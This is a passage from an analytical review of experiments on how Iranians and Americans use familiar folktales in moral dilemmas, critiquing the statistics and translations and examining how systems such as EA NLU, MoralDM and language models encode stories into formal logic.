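The farmer's story followed the usual laboratory pattern, since nearly everyone recalled it when the dilemma kept the farmer, the lamp and the train. The wrestler's story did not follow this pattern. More students thought of Pourya Vali when they read about table tennis and a marriage than when they read about a wrestler in a mosque, although the difference was not statistically significant. Dehghani suggests that the results differed because people learn the two stories differently. The farmer's story has a fixed textbook version, but the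 wrestler's has many oral versions, which may leave people with an outline in which the sport and the building hardly matter.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that retelling strengthens an outline. In experiments reported in *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, Alaoui-Soce and Tamir (2026) found that stories became more structurally stable as people retold them. Retellings were more stable, and more alike from person to person, when the story had a familiar structure. They did not study Iranian folktales, however, and psychologists still dispute how far structure guides memory. Trench, Tavernini and Minervino (2025), in *Accessing distant analogues over surface matches*, describe recent cued-recall studies suggesting that people retrieve distant analogues, whose objects look quite different, more often than situations that are not analogous. But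 in the experiment in *A new experimental paradigm for an old problem*, which was designed to make surface matches and distant analogues equally available in memory, people retrieved surface matches far more often.

The closest thing to a replication tested only memory. In *Analogical Retrieval of Folktales*, Torabian, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave Iranians and Americans new stories built to match the structure of folktales that were either familiar or unfamiliar in their culture. Both groups often recalled the familiar tales and almost never the unfamiliar ones, and they recalled more when surface details also matched. The design improves on the 2009 study because each nationality served as the comparison group for the other. The result strengthens the claim that people recall familiar folktales without hearing them named, but it leaves open whether those tales change anyone's moral judgement.

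### From reminding to choosing

To connect memory with choice, Dehghani looked at the similarities and differences the Iranians had listed. The table shows what percentage of those who reported each kind chose sacrifice.

| Story | Reported structural similarities | Reported structural differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrestler | 92 | 29 |
| Boy soldier | 62 | 14 |
| Farmer | 80 | 42 |

Participants who made the self-interested choice also mentioned structural differences far more often than surface ones. For the wrestler story, 20 of them gave structural differences and two gave surface differences. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that even these participants were reasoning from Pourya Vali's story but found the two cases too different for his example to apply.

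That is the best evidence for analogy in the experiments, since a general fondness for sacrifice would not explain why people's choices correlated with the details they listed. The weakness is that participants chose first and listed the details afterwards. Someone who had already decided that Ali should win, because new clothes are no reason to throw a match, would naturally mention the clothes when asked how Ali's case differed from Pourya Vali's. The list would then be a justification of the choice rather than its cause.

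The question about remindings has a similar problem, because it could have prompted people to search for a story they had not thought of while choosing. One result suggests this effect is small. Rivas, Diaz and Minervino, in *Spontaneous and Voluntary Analogical Retrieval During Problem-Solving and Hypothesis Generation*, found that telling people to look for analogous situations while they solved a problem produced no more remindings than occurred spontaneously. If moral dilemmas work the same way, many of the Iranians probably had the story in mind already, though they could still have decided on other grounds.

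A more direct check is to compare students who named the story with those who did not. Dehghani reports that 76 per cent of the Iranians who recalled Pourya Vali chose sacrifice and 20 per cent chose self-interest, and he treats the gap as support for his account. But most Iranians chose sacrifice anyway. We can estimate the rate among those who did not name the story by subtraction from his figures. In the surface variant, for example, 83 per cent of all participants chose sacrifice, including the 55 per cent who also named the story. The remaining 28 points come from the 34 per cent who did not name it, so about 82 per cent of that group chose sacrifice.

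| Wrestler variant | Chose sacrifice, named Pourya Vali (%) | Chose sacrifice, did not name him (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 83 | 82 |
| Structure | 64 | 66 |
| Combined | 82 | 82 |
| Value | 77 | 61 |

These numbers are approximate because the published figures are rounded and a few people may have left questions blank. Even so, whether a student named the story made almost no difference in three of the four variants. The drop between the surface and structure variants was also about the same size for students who named Pourya Vali and those who did not.

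People may use a story without being able to name it, or may use a different one, and a defender of the analogy account could point to either possibility. In the surface variant, 12 per cent of those who chose sacrifice mentioned some other story. About a fifth mentioned no story at all, and the analogy account still has to explain how they reached the same answer.

The farmer's story looks more favourable. In its surface variant, about 88 per cent of those who named the story chose sacrifice, compared with roughly half of those who did not. However, the second group had only about 15 people.

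### A less deserving request

The drop in the wrestler's case could have a simpler explanation. The structural change makes the request less deserving as well as less like the original, so even a reader who had never heard of Pourya Vali might well see less reason for Ali to lose over expensive clothes than over a marriage.

The same confusion affects the other variants. In the value variant of the wrestler's story, the mother wants her famous son to stay famous, which is hardly a need. In the farmer's structure variant, the risk is less necessary because the manager can reroute the train, and less noble because the man could gain money. The Persian text is more explicit about this motive than the English, giving fame and the prize as his reason for acting. A drop in sacrifice could result from the weaker analogy, the safer alternative or the less noble motive.

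The American group was meant to help distinguish between these explanations. If Americans, who lack the story, had recommended sacrifice equally often for a marriage and for clothes, the Iranian drop could not simply reflect how deserving the mother's request was. But almost no Americans wanted Ali's counterpart to lose in any version. The 7 per cent in the surface variant was probably a single student. A less deserving request cannot lower a rate that is already at zero, so the result cannot show whether the structural change matters to people without the story.

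Dehghani and colleagues speculate that the Americans were following a protected value of their own, respect for the rules of the game. That may be right, but it weakens the case that people reason from stories. If a general value can explain without any narrative why Americans refuse to throw a match, then another, such as generosity, might explain why Iranians accept it.

For the boy soldier, the American rates were not at the floor. They fell from 33 per cent in the surface variant to 17 per cent in the structure variant, a drop of 16 points, compared with 18 among the Iranians. The American drop was not statistically significant, because each group had only about a dozen Americans and the drop amounts to roughly two people. This result does not show that Americans were indifferent to the change.

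The contrast is clearest for the farmer. Iranian support for sacrifice fell by 36 points between the surface and combined variants, while American support rose by two. But with about 16 Americans per group, the margin of error on the American difference is roughly 35 points in either direction.

### Why the combined variants failed

Dehghani attributes the high scores of the combined variants to competing stories. When a dilemma resembles Pourya Vali's story neither on the surface nor in structure, the student may think of another Iranian tale of sacrifice and still recommend losing. In the wrestler's combined variant, 31 per cent of those who chose sacrifice mentioned another story, compared with 12 per cent in the surface variant.

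He tested this idea with the farmer's story. Because it has one dominant version, he expected there to be fewer closely related stories. If competing stories had caused the anomaly, the anomaly should disappear in this test. It did, with support for sacrifice in the combined variant falling to 47 per cent.

The explanation is reasonable, but Dehghani devised it after seeing the results. It also fits the wrestler better than the boy soldier, for whom the difference in the number of other stories was not significant (*p* = 0.16). The structural change to the farmer's story introduced a bribe of sorts, so that story differed from the others in more than its number of competitors. A test of competition alone would have used the same kind of change in every story.

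The boy soldier results may have a more mundane explanation. Dehghani prints the Persian texts at the end of his dissertation, and they do not match the English versions in the body. All four Persian variants mention that other units could stop the enemy, but in English only the structure and combined variants do. The Persian surface and combined variants are almost word for word the same. If the students read these texts, the two groups were answering the same question, which would explain their similar scores of 50 and 45 per cent without competing stories.

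The same comparison undermines the successful part of the result. The relation meant to distinguish the structure variant from the surface variant was present in both, so it cannot have caused the drop from 50 to 32 per cent. The surface and combined groups also differed in how often they recalled Hossein's story, at 93 and 77 per cent, which Dehghani reports as significant at the 1 per cent level. Two groups that read the same text should rarely differ by that much. Only the comparison between the surface and value variants is still clean, as their Persian texts differ mainly in saying that the boy is a Serb and the buses are Bosnian. Support for sacrifice fell from 50 to 30 per cent, but Iranians could easily have sympathised with the Bosnians without thinking of Hossein.

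The Persian texts for the wrestler have a smaller fault. In the structure and combined variants, Ali reflects that his opponent needs the money more than he does and that winning would break the mother's heart. The surface variant omits both thoughts. The students who read about the expensive clothes were thus also told that the need was real, which blurs the relation the variant was meant to remove. This fault cannot explain why the combined variant scored higher than the structure variant, because both contain the passage. It does show how an unfaithful translation can spoil an experiment before any program processes the story.

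The answer choices also differed. Iranians could have the boy inform his commander, while Americans had to choose between "run away" and "sacrifice his own life". Running away sounds cowardly and informing the commander sounds sensible, so the two groups' overall levels of sacrifice are not comparable. In the Persian version with the train, the farmer goes to a bus station in the printed answers.

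Finally, the Americans evidently answered more than one dilemma, since 12 of their 18 remindings for the boy soldier and 11 of 16 for the farmer were of other stories from the experiment. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that superhero films may have encouraged the Americans to choose sacrifice in the boy soldier's case, but most of their remindings for that dilemma came from the questionnaire. One dilemma about sacrifice may have influenced the answer to the next, and the same could have happened in Iran.

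### How much the numbers can bear

The Iranian groups were of reasonable size, with about 90 people per variant for the first two stories and 120 for the third. But Dehghani reports 35 chi-square tests, which check whether two proportions differ by more than chance would usually produce, and he does not adjust for the number of tests. Four variants make six possible pairs, so at least one pair is fairly likely to differ by luck.

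The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. With six pairs, a chi-square value has to exceed about 6.96 instead of 3.84. The largest value for the wrestler's choices, 6.53, narrowly misses this threshold, and the largest for the boy soldier's, 5.64, also falls short. One of the wrestler comparisons, at 3.79, falls just short of even the ordinary threshold, although Dehghani lists it as significant. The farmer's values of 18.05 and 33.25 are far above the threshold of about 5.73 for three pairs.

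So the farmer's story strongly supports the prediction, the wrestler's supports it modestly, and the boy soldier's should probably carry little weight. The farmer's result shows that Iranians responded to the structural change, but not that they did so because they were comparing the man with the farmer in their schoolbook.

Dehghani also ran a logistic regression for each story and found that the Iranian and American answers differed significantly. The figures he reports do not separate a difference in how the variants affected each group from a difference in how often each group chose sacrifice overall. The overall difference is not in doubt for the wrestler story. In a footnote, he calculates that a larger American group would have been unlikely to show all the differences seen among the Iranians. That calculation uses the American rates already observed, so it cannot correct for a floor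 effect or for the uncertainty of a rate based on twelve people.

### Later work on moral stories

No direct replication of the choice results seems to have appeared. *Analogy and moral decision making* (Dehghani, Gentner and colleagues, 2009) describes two experiments on Iranians and Americans, but its abstract largely repeats the conference paper's, so it shouldn't be counted as independent confirmation. Dehghani planned a reverse study that would give Iranians dilemmas based on American stories, such as the one about George Washington being unable to tell a lie. The John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on character and virtue, describes a project on moral narratives as a response to "surprisingly little experimental work" on how such narratives influence behaviour.

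Most of the relevant later experiments study children's honesty with a more direct method. The experimenter tells a child a story and then gives the child a chance to lie. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* calls the earlier evidence "limited and mixed" and describes one study in which about half of the children told the truth after a story in which honesty was rewarded, compared with about 30 per cent without the story. In *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, stories that emphasised the good results of honesty made children aged seven to ten more honest but had no significant effect at eleven. Stories about the bad results of lying had no significant effect at any of these ages.

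These experiments have an advantage over the Iranian ones because the researchers control who hears the story. They also show that a story's effect can depend on its ending, which matters to anyone shortening a tale for a program. But a child who has just heard a story about telling the truth differs greatly from an adult who remembers a story about a wrestler from childhood. The child also needs little analogy to apply a story about honesty to a decision about whether to be honest.

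### A better test

A better experiment would begin with members of the community who do not know the story. Iranians who went to school abroad may have missed the farmer's tale while learning much the same values at home. If knowledge of the story matters, they should respond less to the structural change than Iranians who read the story in class. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who grow up abroad differ in other ways. Researchers would also have to ask participants directly whether they know the story, since someone who doesn't think of Pourya Vali may still have heard of him.

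Teaching the story to outsiders would give stronger evidence, since the researchers could assign it at random. Some Americans would learn the wrestler's story, others would learn the farmer's, and the rest would read something unrelated to sacrifice. A week later, in what looked like a separate study, they would all judge Ali's case in either the marriage or the clothes version. The competing explanations then make different predictions:

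- If people reason by analogy, the wrestler's story should increase support for losing mainly in the marriage version.
- If any story about sacrifice puts people in a generous mood, the farmer's story should work about as well, and in both versions.
- If only the merits of the request matter, everyone should prefer losing for a marriage to losing for clothes, whichever story they learned.

To avoid a floor effect, the researchers would first need a dilemma that divides untaught Americans fairly evenly. They would also need another group to rate how deserving each request is, so that the variants could differ in structure but not in merit. Half of the participants should report what the dilemma reminds them of before choosing, and the other half afterwards. People who do not know the hypothesis should classify the answers.

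Preregistration means publishing the predictions, the main comparison, the sample size and the coding rules before collecting data. It would have made clear whether the competing-stories explanation was predicted or added after the results were known, and it would have forced a decision about sample size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 83 to 65 per cent within one group, researchers need about 90 people per variant, which is roughly what the Iranian study had. To show that the drop is larger in one group than in another, when the second group is evenly divided and unaffected by the change, they need about 210 people per variant in each group. The American groups had about 12 to 16.

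## Turning a story into formal statements

The students who judged Ali's case read about it in ordinary Persian, but a program can match only the causes and intentions that someone has written out for it. If the logical version of Pourya Vali's match records only that a wrestler lost, no later step can recover why he lost.

### What the notation has to hold

Most of the necessary elements appear in the wrestler's story. The convoy dilemma supplies the numbers.

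| Element | Example | What a program would confuse without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and their roles | Pourya Vali gives, the young athlete receives | the helper and the helped |
| Options not taken | he could have won | a sacrifice and an ordinary defeat |
| Causes | his losing lets the athlete buy a house | help and coincidence |
| Side effects | losing damages his standing | a costly favour and a free one |
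| Beliefs | he thinks the athlete needs the money more | generosity and a misunderstanding |
| Intentions | he loses on purpose | a gift and a bad day |
| Numbers affected | 100 people die or 1,000 do | a large rescue and a small one |
| The choice made | he loses | a precedent and an open question |

Options and beliefs are awkward to formalize because they concern things that did not happen or that exist only in somebody's mind. A program that stored both "he wins the match" and "he loses the match" as plain facts would contain a contradiction. The notation therefore needs containers, such as "possible" or "Pourya Vali believes", where a modeller can put a statement without asserting it.

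### How EA NLU works

At Northwestern, a language system called EA NLU (Explanation Agent Natural Language Understanding) did most of the work of turning stories into formal statements. The fullest account of the system is a dissertation by one of its developers, *A Pragmatic Approach to Computational Narrative Understanding* (Tomai, 2009).

A person first rewrites the text in simplified English, mostly by splitting long sentences. Ritov and Baron put the order to the convoy, the rescue and the 100 deaths into one sentence, and the simplified version spreads them over three. The rewriter also dropped a remark that airplanes cannot be used. The remark stops human readers from inventing a third option, but the program only considers options in the text. The system restricts grammar but leaves vocabulary open, so developers can usually extend it by adding words (Tomai and Forbus, 2009, *EA NLU*).

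A parser then finds each sentence's possible grammatical structures. The opening sentence of the convoy dilemma has two, because "in Africa" can describe either the famine or the transporting. Next, the system looks up each word's possible meanings in ResearchCyc, Cycorp's hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge. MoralDM used a subset of 1.4 million facts. The entry for a verb lists its senses and the roles that go with each one. "Save", for example, can mean rescuing someone, keeping something or saving a computer file. "Trucks" can mean truck drivers. Tomai lists five points of ambiguity in the opening sentence, each with two or three options, which makes up to 108 combinations.

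In the MoralDM experiments, a person chose among these readings. The screen showed the options for one word or phrase at a time, and the experimenter never had to edit the finished logic. The system automatically determined what each pronoun referred to.

Tomai and Forbus later automated the choice of readings with abduction, reasoning backwards from a conclusion to assumptions that would support it. The program starts from the facts that MoralDM needs, such as a choice and its consequences, and searches for readings that would make them true. It may assume only readings that the parser has already produced. It found the required facts in all four dilemmas tested. One dilemma had about 694 million possible combinations of readings, and the search made about 83,000 assumptions. The program left some ambiguities unresolved, such as different ways to represent a species of fish, because they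 did not affect the decision.

Success in that test meant finding the facts MoralDM needs, rather than agreeing with a human reader about each word. Searching for those facts favours readings that contain a dilemma. This is sensible for texts from experiments on dilemmas, but riskier for a folktale whose hero may never have weighed two options.

The chosen readings go into discourse representation structures, a notation linguists developed to track what a text is about. Each structure is a box that lists entities and statements about them, and one box can sit inside another under a label. The 1,000 expected deaths go into a box labelled `willBe`, and the rescue into one labelled `possible`. The relation `beliefs` links Pourya Vali to a box containing his thought about who needs the money. These labels let the program reason about deaths without treating them as having occurred.

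None of the simplified sentences states that the reader faces a choice, so rules have to infer one. If a text describes an expected harm and a chance to intervene, one rule adds doing nothing as an option. Another rule identifies the expected deaths as what the people need saving from and adds that the rescue would prevent those deaths.

Statements about intentions also come from rules. The farmer's story mentions the risk to his life before his choice, so Tomai's rule produces the statement that he intended both to save the passengers and to risk his life. When the main character has not yet chosen, as in Ali's case, the rule produces a conditional statement about what he would intend if he picked each option.

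This treats every stated consequence as intended, including those the character merely foresaw. Anyone who accepts the principle of double effect would object. MoralDM recovers part of the distinction between intended and foreseen consequences by checking what the person acts on. The program treats a case differently if the person thrown is also the person killed, as when somebody throws a guest onto the restaurant bomb.

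The finished encodings of the eight dilemmas that Tomai reports had 66 facts on average, 16 of which came from rules. The retellings of the Iranian stories averaged 109 facts, with only three from rules. MoralDM's moral rules used 35 per cent of the facts in the Iranian cases, but the comparison with stored stories used all of them. A detail that the moral rules don't use can therefore still affect how similar two stories seem.

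### One sentence in full

The last sentence of the simplified convoy dilemma is "The order will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp." Dehghani prints EA NLU's encoding of the whole dilemma, in which nine statements represent this sentence.

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(isa order131049 Ordering-CommunicationAct)` | There is an act of ordering. The number distinguishes it from any other order. |
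| `(causes-SitProp order131049 (and …))` | The order makes all the statements inside the brackets true. They are the seven below. |
| `(isa set-of-people131188 Set-Mathematical)` | There is a set. |
| `(cardinality set-of-people131188 100)` | The set has 100 members. |
| `(relationMemberInstance isa set-of-people131188 Person)` | Each member is a person. |
| `(isa die131270 Dying)` | There is an event of dying. |
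| `(relationInstanceMember objectOfStateChange die131270 set-of-people131188)` | Each member of the set dies in it. |
| `(isa refugee-camp129739 RefugeeCamp)` | There is a refugee camp. |
| `(in-UnderspecifiedContainer die131270 refugee-camp129739)` | The dying happens in that camp. |

The word "first" is missing, and the last statement names the wrong camp. Elsewhere in the encoding, `refugee-camp129739` is the camp where the 1,000 people are and where the order sends the convoy. The first camp is `refugee-camp127421`. As printed, the convoy's arrival causes 100 deaths at the same camp to which it is bringing food.

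MoralDM still reaches the expected verdict because it counts the lives without checking where they are. But nobody could use this encoding to explain why the 100 people die. Tomai's version of the sentence has "would" where Dehghani's has "will", and its encoding does include a statement that the camp is the first in a series. It also puts the causal link inside a box for hypothetical events, and the deaths inside another box within that one.

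The rules then add the choice as a selecting event with two options, the order and inaction. Choosing the order causes the rescue, and choosing inaction causes the 1,000 deaths. Many people would object to the second statement because they think letting someone die differs from causing a death. The notation uses the same causal relation for both, but MoralDM later restores this distinction with a rule that prefers inaction when a protected value is at stake.

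### Why automate the translation?

A modeller who encodes stories by hand can shape them to give the result she wants, even without meaning to. If she expects Ali's case to match Pourya Vali's, she might write "gives up status for someone in need" in both encodings, and the program will find them alike. Dehghani and colleagues call this problem tailorability, the possibility that someone chose a representation to make a particular example work instead of following a uniform convention.

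EA NLU reduces the problem because its word meanings mostly come from a knowledge base that another organisation built, and because several projects share the system. For example, Forbus's group also used it to model how people assign blame and revise scientific concepts. A modeller therefore cannot easily invent a relation for one story without leaving a trace in a system that others use. Automation also saves time, since writing predicate calculus by hand is slow and takes expertise.

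But people still do the rewriting, and they influence the result considerably. Tomai prints the original and simplified versions of twelve short texts from the two sets of psychology experiments. The originals vary a good deal, but nearly all the simplified versions follow one pattern, in which some harm will happen, "you can save them" by an action, and the action will cause a smaller harm. In one original, an employee of the train company could redirect a train, but in the simplified version "you" can. In another, a logging company offers to spare a large forest in exchange for a smaller one in a national park. The simplified version leaves out the park, although the smaller forest's protected status may be what made people reluctant to trade it.

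The similarities that MoralDM's analogical part then detects among these dilemmas come partly from the original dilemmas and partly from the person who rewrote them.

Developers can also shape a story when they extend the system to handle it. Tomai recorded how much he had to add for six of Aesop's fables. The first two needed five and six new grammar rules, and the four he parsed some months later needed only one or two each. The need for new word meanings did not decline in the same way. Between 15 and 53 per cent of the meanings used in each fable were new, and the highest figure came from one of the later four. With each addition, a developer could make the story fit the model. A project could limit this by fixing its vocabulary before it encodes the test cases, and by having someone who does not know what the model predicts rewrite the stories.

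### The stories it could not translate

In one test, Dehghani and colleagues ran MoralDM on all twelve dilemmas from Ritov and Baron's paper. EA NLU could not translate eight of them, so the researchers encoded those by hand.

Eight of the twelve dilemmas were encoded by hand, which weakens the test as evidence about tailorability. In *MoralDM*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues describe comparing each dilemma with the other eleven, so at least seven of the eleven stored cases in every comparison were hand-made. MoralDM's choices matched those of most participants on eleven of the twelve dilemmas. The agreement may be genuine, but it does not show that the method works on stories the modellers did not encode themselves.

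Readers cannot settle the matter by inspecting the encodings either. The same paper illustrates a dilemma about road-safety funds with the same five statements it uses for the convoy, including the number on the order. This is probably a mistake in preparing the figure, but it is a good reason to publish every encoding in full.

The failure rate is from 2008, when the developers were still extending the system. By the following year, it could process simplified versions of all three Iranian stories and eleven of their variants. Those stories are about ten sentences long, and a person rewrote each one beforehand. Neither result shows how well the system would process a story in the teller's own words.

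### Other notations, on one fable

In Aesop's fable of the ass, the fox and the lion, the ass and the fox agree to protect each other. They go hunting and meet a lion. The fox offers to hand over the ass in exchange for his own life, then assures the ass of his safety and leads him into a pit. Once the ass is trapped, the lion attacks the fox first. The moral is "Never trust your enemy."

The wrong in this story is betrayal, which depends on what the fox promised, what he wanted, and what the ass did not know. Tomai encoded the story with EA NLU and added a layer that records what each sentence does for the plot. The two animals start with a shared goal of protection, which the lion threatens. The fox's promise advances that goal for himself and defeats it for the ass. The encoding also records that the fox knows about the promise but the ass does not. It does not label this a betrayal, but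 structure mapping could still align the fable with any other story whose encoding had the same parts.

The simplified moral reads "Do not trust your enemy" because EA NLU had only limited support for general statements such as those with "never". This is a drawback in a system for learning norms, since a norm is a general statement.

The story intention graph is built around the characters' purposes. *DramaBank* (Elson, 2012) presents it as a way to combine goals, plans, intentions, outcomes, feelings and time in one notation. In this fable, it could link the fox's promise to his plan to survive, and the lion's attack to the failure of that plan. It can also represent what a character hopes, fears or feels obliged to do, as well as events on alternative timelines. Alternative timelines would suit the story of Pourya Vali, which depends on a victory that never happens.

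People create these graphs by hand. *Building a Bank of Semantically Encoded Narratives* (2010) describes how annotators restate a text by choosing terms from fixed vocabularies, which limits their freedom to invent convenient relations. *PersonaBank* (2017) went beyond classics and applied the method to 108 personal narratives on subjects such as romance, sports and the weather, so the method can probably handle a story in a grandmother's own words.

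Mark Finlayson annotated fifteen Russian folktales in English translation, recording who did what, in what order, and which role each event played in the plot. The roles come from the folklorist Vladimir Propp, whose list includes "trickery" and "complicity". Those two labels fit the fox's assurance and the ass's trust well. Propp's list fits the wrestler less well, because he derived it from Russian wonder tales, in which a hero more often defeats an opponent than lets him win. A collector who applies one tradition's plot labels to another tradition's stories risks hiding what is distinctive about the second.

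Genesis, a story-understanding system that Patrick Winston's group built at MIT, lets the modeller change the simulated reader instead. It takes short stories in plain English, fills in missing links with common-sense rules, and searches for larger patterns such as revenge. A modeller could define betrayal as a pattern and have Genesis find it in the fable. Since the rules and patterns are separate from the story, changing them can produce different interpretations of the same text for readers from different cultures. *Old Man Coyote Stories* (Yarlott, 2014) applies Genesis to tales of the Crow people of the northern Great Plains. However, whoever writes the patterns largely decides which morals the program can find.

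Abstract meaning representation (AMR) is the most widely used of these notations, but it is designed for single sentences. It turns each sentence into a graph of events and participants and ignores tense. "The order will cause 100 people to die" and "the order caused 100 people to die" have the same graph, so a model that relied on AMR alone could treat a warning as a report. Its successor, uniform meaning representation, also records time, links between sentences, and whether the text presents an event as certain or only possible. It is also intended for many languages, so a project on Iranian stories could in principle annotate the Persian directly, without going through English.

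### Language models as parsers

EA NLU predates the language models that can now process ordinary prose easily. Such a model could rewrite a story in simplified English, choose among possible interpretations, or write the logical statements directly.

Forbus's group has combined the two approaches. Its Companion program integrates memory, reasoning and language, and includes a descendant of EA NLU. Constantine Nakos and Forbus have described using that parser together with BERT, a small language model from 2018.

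Having a model write the logic outright is a harder test. In 2023, Allyson Ettinger and colleagues asked GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to produce Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) graphs. The models reproduced the format reliably and often identified the main event and its participants, but they made frequent serious errors. Almost none of their graphs were entirely correct, even when the prompt included worked examples. These models are far out of date, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do. But requiring the whole graph to be correct is still the right standard for moral stories.

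The usual scores for semantic parsers give partial credit for each correct piece of a graph. The encoding of the convoy sentence would score well because eight of its nine statements are right, even though the ninth puts 100 deaths in the wrong camp. In a moral story, a single reversed role or missing "not" can turn a sacrifice into a theft, yet barely lower an average over all the statements.

Encoding stories consistently matters as much as encoding each one accurately. Structure mapping aligns relations of the same kind, so two reasonable encodings may fail to align if one has Pourya Vali "forfeit" the match and the other has Ali "lose deliberately". A language model that writes freely may well use different terms from one run to the next. Requiring it to select terms from a fixed list, as the annotators of story graphs do, would reduce this problem.

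If a famous story such as Pourya Vali's appears many times in a model's training data, the model may add details that the given version lacks, such as his reputation for never losing. The encoding would then describe the commonly known story instead of the teller's version. Researchers can check for this by giving the model an altered version, in which the mother prays for expensive clothes instead of a house, and seeing whether the house still appears in the output.

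### Choosing a notation and a parser

The most useful test of a notation is to encode pairs of stories with one deliberate difference. A modeller can encode the marriage and clothes versions of Ali's dilemma, then the table-tennis and wrestling versions. The first two encodings should differ in what the money is for and whom it helps, and the second two only in objects and settings. A notation that cannot express the first difference is unsuitable, even if it describes everything else well.

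The notation should also keep the rejected option after the character has chosen, and be able to state general norms as well as particular events. If the stories are not in English, support for their original language should count heavily in choosing a notation, because it removes a translation step.

The modeller should ask how much of the parsing a person still has to do and whether the system records that work. A semi-automatic system that logs each rewrite and each choice of interpretation may be easier to check than a fully automatic one that returns only the final logical statements. Two people should independently encode the same sample of stories, without knowing which verdicts the model is supposed to reach.

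The best way to produce the statements depends largely on the number of stories. With three, careful annotation by hand is practical and probably more reliable than any parser, provided that the annotators use a fixed vocabulary. With three hundred, a language model can write the first drafts, and people can spend their time on the statements about causes, beliefs and intentions.

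## Finding what translation lost or added

Whether a person or a language model drafts the logic, somebody has to compare it with the story as people tell it. Readers can do this for the wrestler's story because Dehghani printed the full English text, the simplified text and the logic together in an appendix. The logic contains several mistakes, including one that makes Pourya Vali the speaker of the mother's prayer. MoralDM still recommended that Ali lose the table-tennis match, as most of the students did, so a correct verdict doesn't prove that the story was encoded correctly.

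### Before anyone writes the story down

The first changes happen in the telling, where even basic facts about the wrestler vary. Majzooban's *Champion Pourya-ye Vali*, a web page about him, mentions that two towns claim his tomb, one in Uzbekistan and one in Iran. The page also reprints Dehghani's English text under the heading "Base Story", almost certainly copied from the research. Someone who later searched the web for versions of the tale could easily mistake this copy for independent evidence of how Iranians tell it. Dehghani's appendix also wrongly credits the story to Ritov and Baron, apparently because somebody copied the heading from the convoy dilemma.

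Breithaupt, Gardner and colleagues (2013), in *The Disappearance of Moral Choice in Serially Reproduced Narratives*, studied how retelling can change a moral choice in a story. One participant read a short story and wrote it down from memory, and the next participant read that version. In one story, Jessica works at the till of a university canteen and sees her friend Susan, who has little money, hide an apple in her bag. The story stops as Jessica starts to ring up the food, leaving open whether she will confront Susan. After a single retelling, 23 of the 30 first-person versions, narrated by either Jessica or Susan, kept the open ending, compared with 6 of the 15 third-person versions. In more than half of the third-person versions, the reteller made Jessica's decision for her, always by having her let the theft pass.

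In another story, Max is on his way to a job interview when he sees two boys steal an old man's umbrella and throw it into a bush. They haven't noticed he is right behind them, so he could step in. Within five retellings, the choice of whether to intervene was missing in 10 of 26 cases. In one retelling, he walks on, wondering what kind of place he has come to. When the boys kept the umbrella, 12 of 14 retellings preserved the chance to intervene, but those were all first retellings, so the two figures are not comparable.

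These were small pilot studies, and the participants had no reason to care about the stories. A parent who tells a child about Pourya Vali wants to teach something and probably takes care to keep his choice to lose. That choice is more likely to disappear when a fieldworker writes the tale up from memory that evening, or an assistant summarises it. If the summary omits that Pourya Vali could have won, his defeat looks like any other. Alaoui-Soce and Tamir found that retelling makes stories more structurally stable, which is only partly reassuring because the stable version could leave out the choice.

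### From Persian into English

Dehghani's appendix includes Persian texts of the retellings but not of the base story, so readers can check the translation only for the retellings. Some differences from the English look minor. In Persian, Ali comes across an old woman praying for her son, and readers must infer from her words that the son is his opponent. The English introduces her as the young athlete's mother. In the Persian table-tennis version, the narrator offers Ali a choice between winning and making the old mother happy, and only the answer options mention losing.

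In the value variant, where Ali is the challenger, he can "try" to win in the Persian text, while his counterpart in the English text can win. This one-word difference could have affected the answers, because a challenger who may well lose anyway gives up less by losing on purpose.

Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, tested moral content on a much larger scale, using a Claude language model to translate about 50,000 Reddit and Twitter posts from English into Polish. Annotators had already labelled the English posts for five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Skórski trained simple classifiers to detect each theme in each language and scored them by the probability that a classifier ranks a random post with the theme above a random post without it (0.5 is chance). Across each collection as a whole, the Polish classifiers scored 0.001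 to 0.019 lower than the English ones, and the gap was largest for authority.

This is encouraging evidence that themes survive translation, but the test reveals little about plots. "The champion helps the challenger" and "the challenger helps the champion" are both about care, so a translation that swapped the two men could pass. Skórski attributes the authority gap to real differences in how Poles express authority. He may be right, but the Polish posts kept the labels from the English ones, and no Polish speaker relabelled them.

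Skórski also had a Claude model grade about 200 translations from each of ten groups of posts. It found errors, such as reversed meanings and bad grammar, in 1.5 per cent of them. That rate is low for a survey of social media, but if each sentence of a ten-sentence story independently had the same chance of an error, about one story in seven would contain one. The grader also came from the same family of models as the translator, so it may have missed some of the translator's errors.

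In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of how language models make moral judgements in different languages, two native Chinese speakers fluent in English checked a random sample of translations in both directions and confirmed that the meaning and moral framing had survived. The study also compared collections by how similar the translations were to the originals, using a similarity score. The models' behaviour shifted more on the collection with the higher score (0.79 against 0.71), which the study treats as evidence that translation did not cause the shifts. But the score may miss morally important changes, so the human check is more convincing evidence.

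### From English into simplified English

The person who simplified the wrestler's story left out the champion's unbeaten record, and nothing in the simplified text makes up for it. They also dropped the words "on purpose", but this did little harm because the text has the wrestler choose to lose, which already implies a purpose.

The translation dropped the prayer's first word, "God", so the request is addressed to nobody in particular and the logic has an unfilled placeholder for the helper. MoralDM can compare two sporting matches without this information, but a model of religious norms would need it.

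Along with the sentence about the house, the rewriter added that losing would "risk his status". Few readers would object, since in the full text Pourya Vali can keep that status by winning. But the farmer also risks his life by standing in front of the train, so the word "risk" gives the two stories a common form, in which a man risks something valuable to benefit someone else. If a program later finds the stories similar, that is partly because of the verb the rewriter chose.

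The shortest change, from "and" to "to", may be the most important. In the full text, Pourya Vali could lose the match "and make the old mother happy", but in the simplified text he can lose it "to make the old mother happy". This makes her happiness the purpose of losing rather than a result. A mother who wanted expensive clothes would be just as happy to get them, so a model that took the mother's happiness as the point of the story would have little basis for distinguishing the two requests.

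### What the logic contains

Turned back into prose as literally as possible, the printed logic comes to roughly this:

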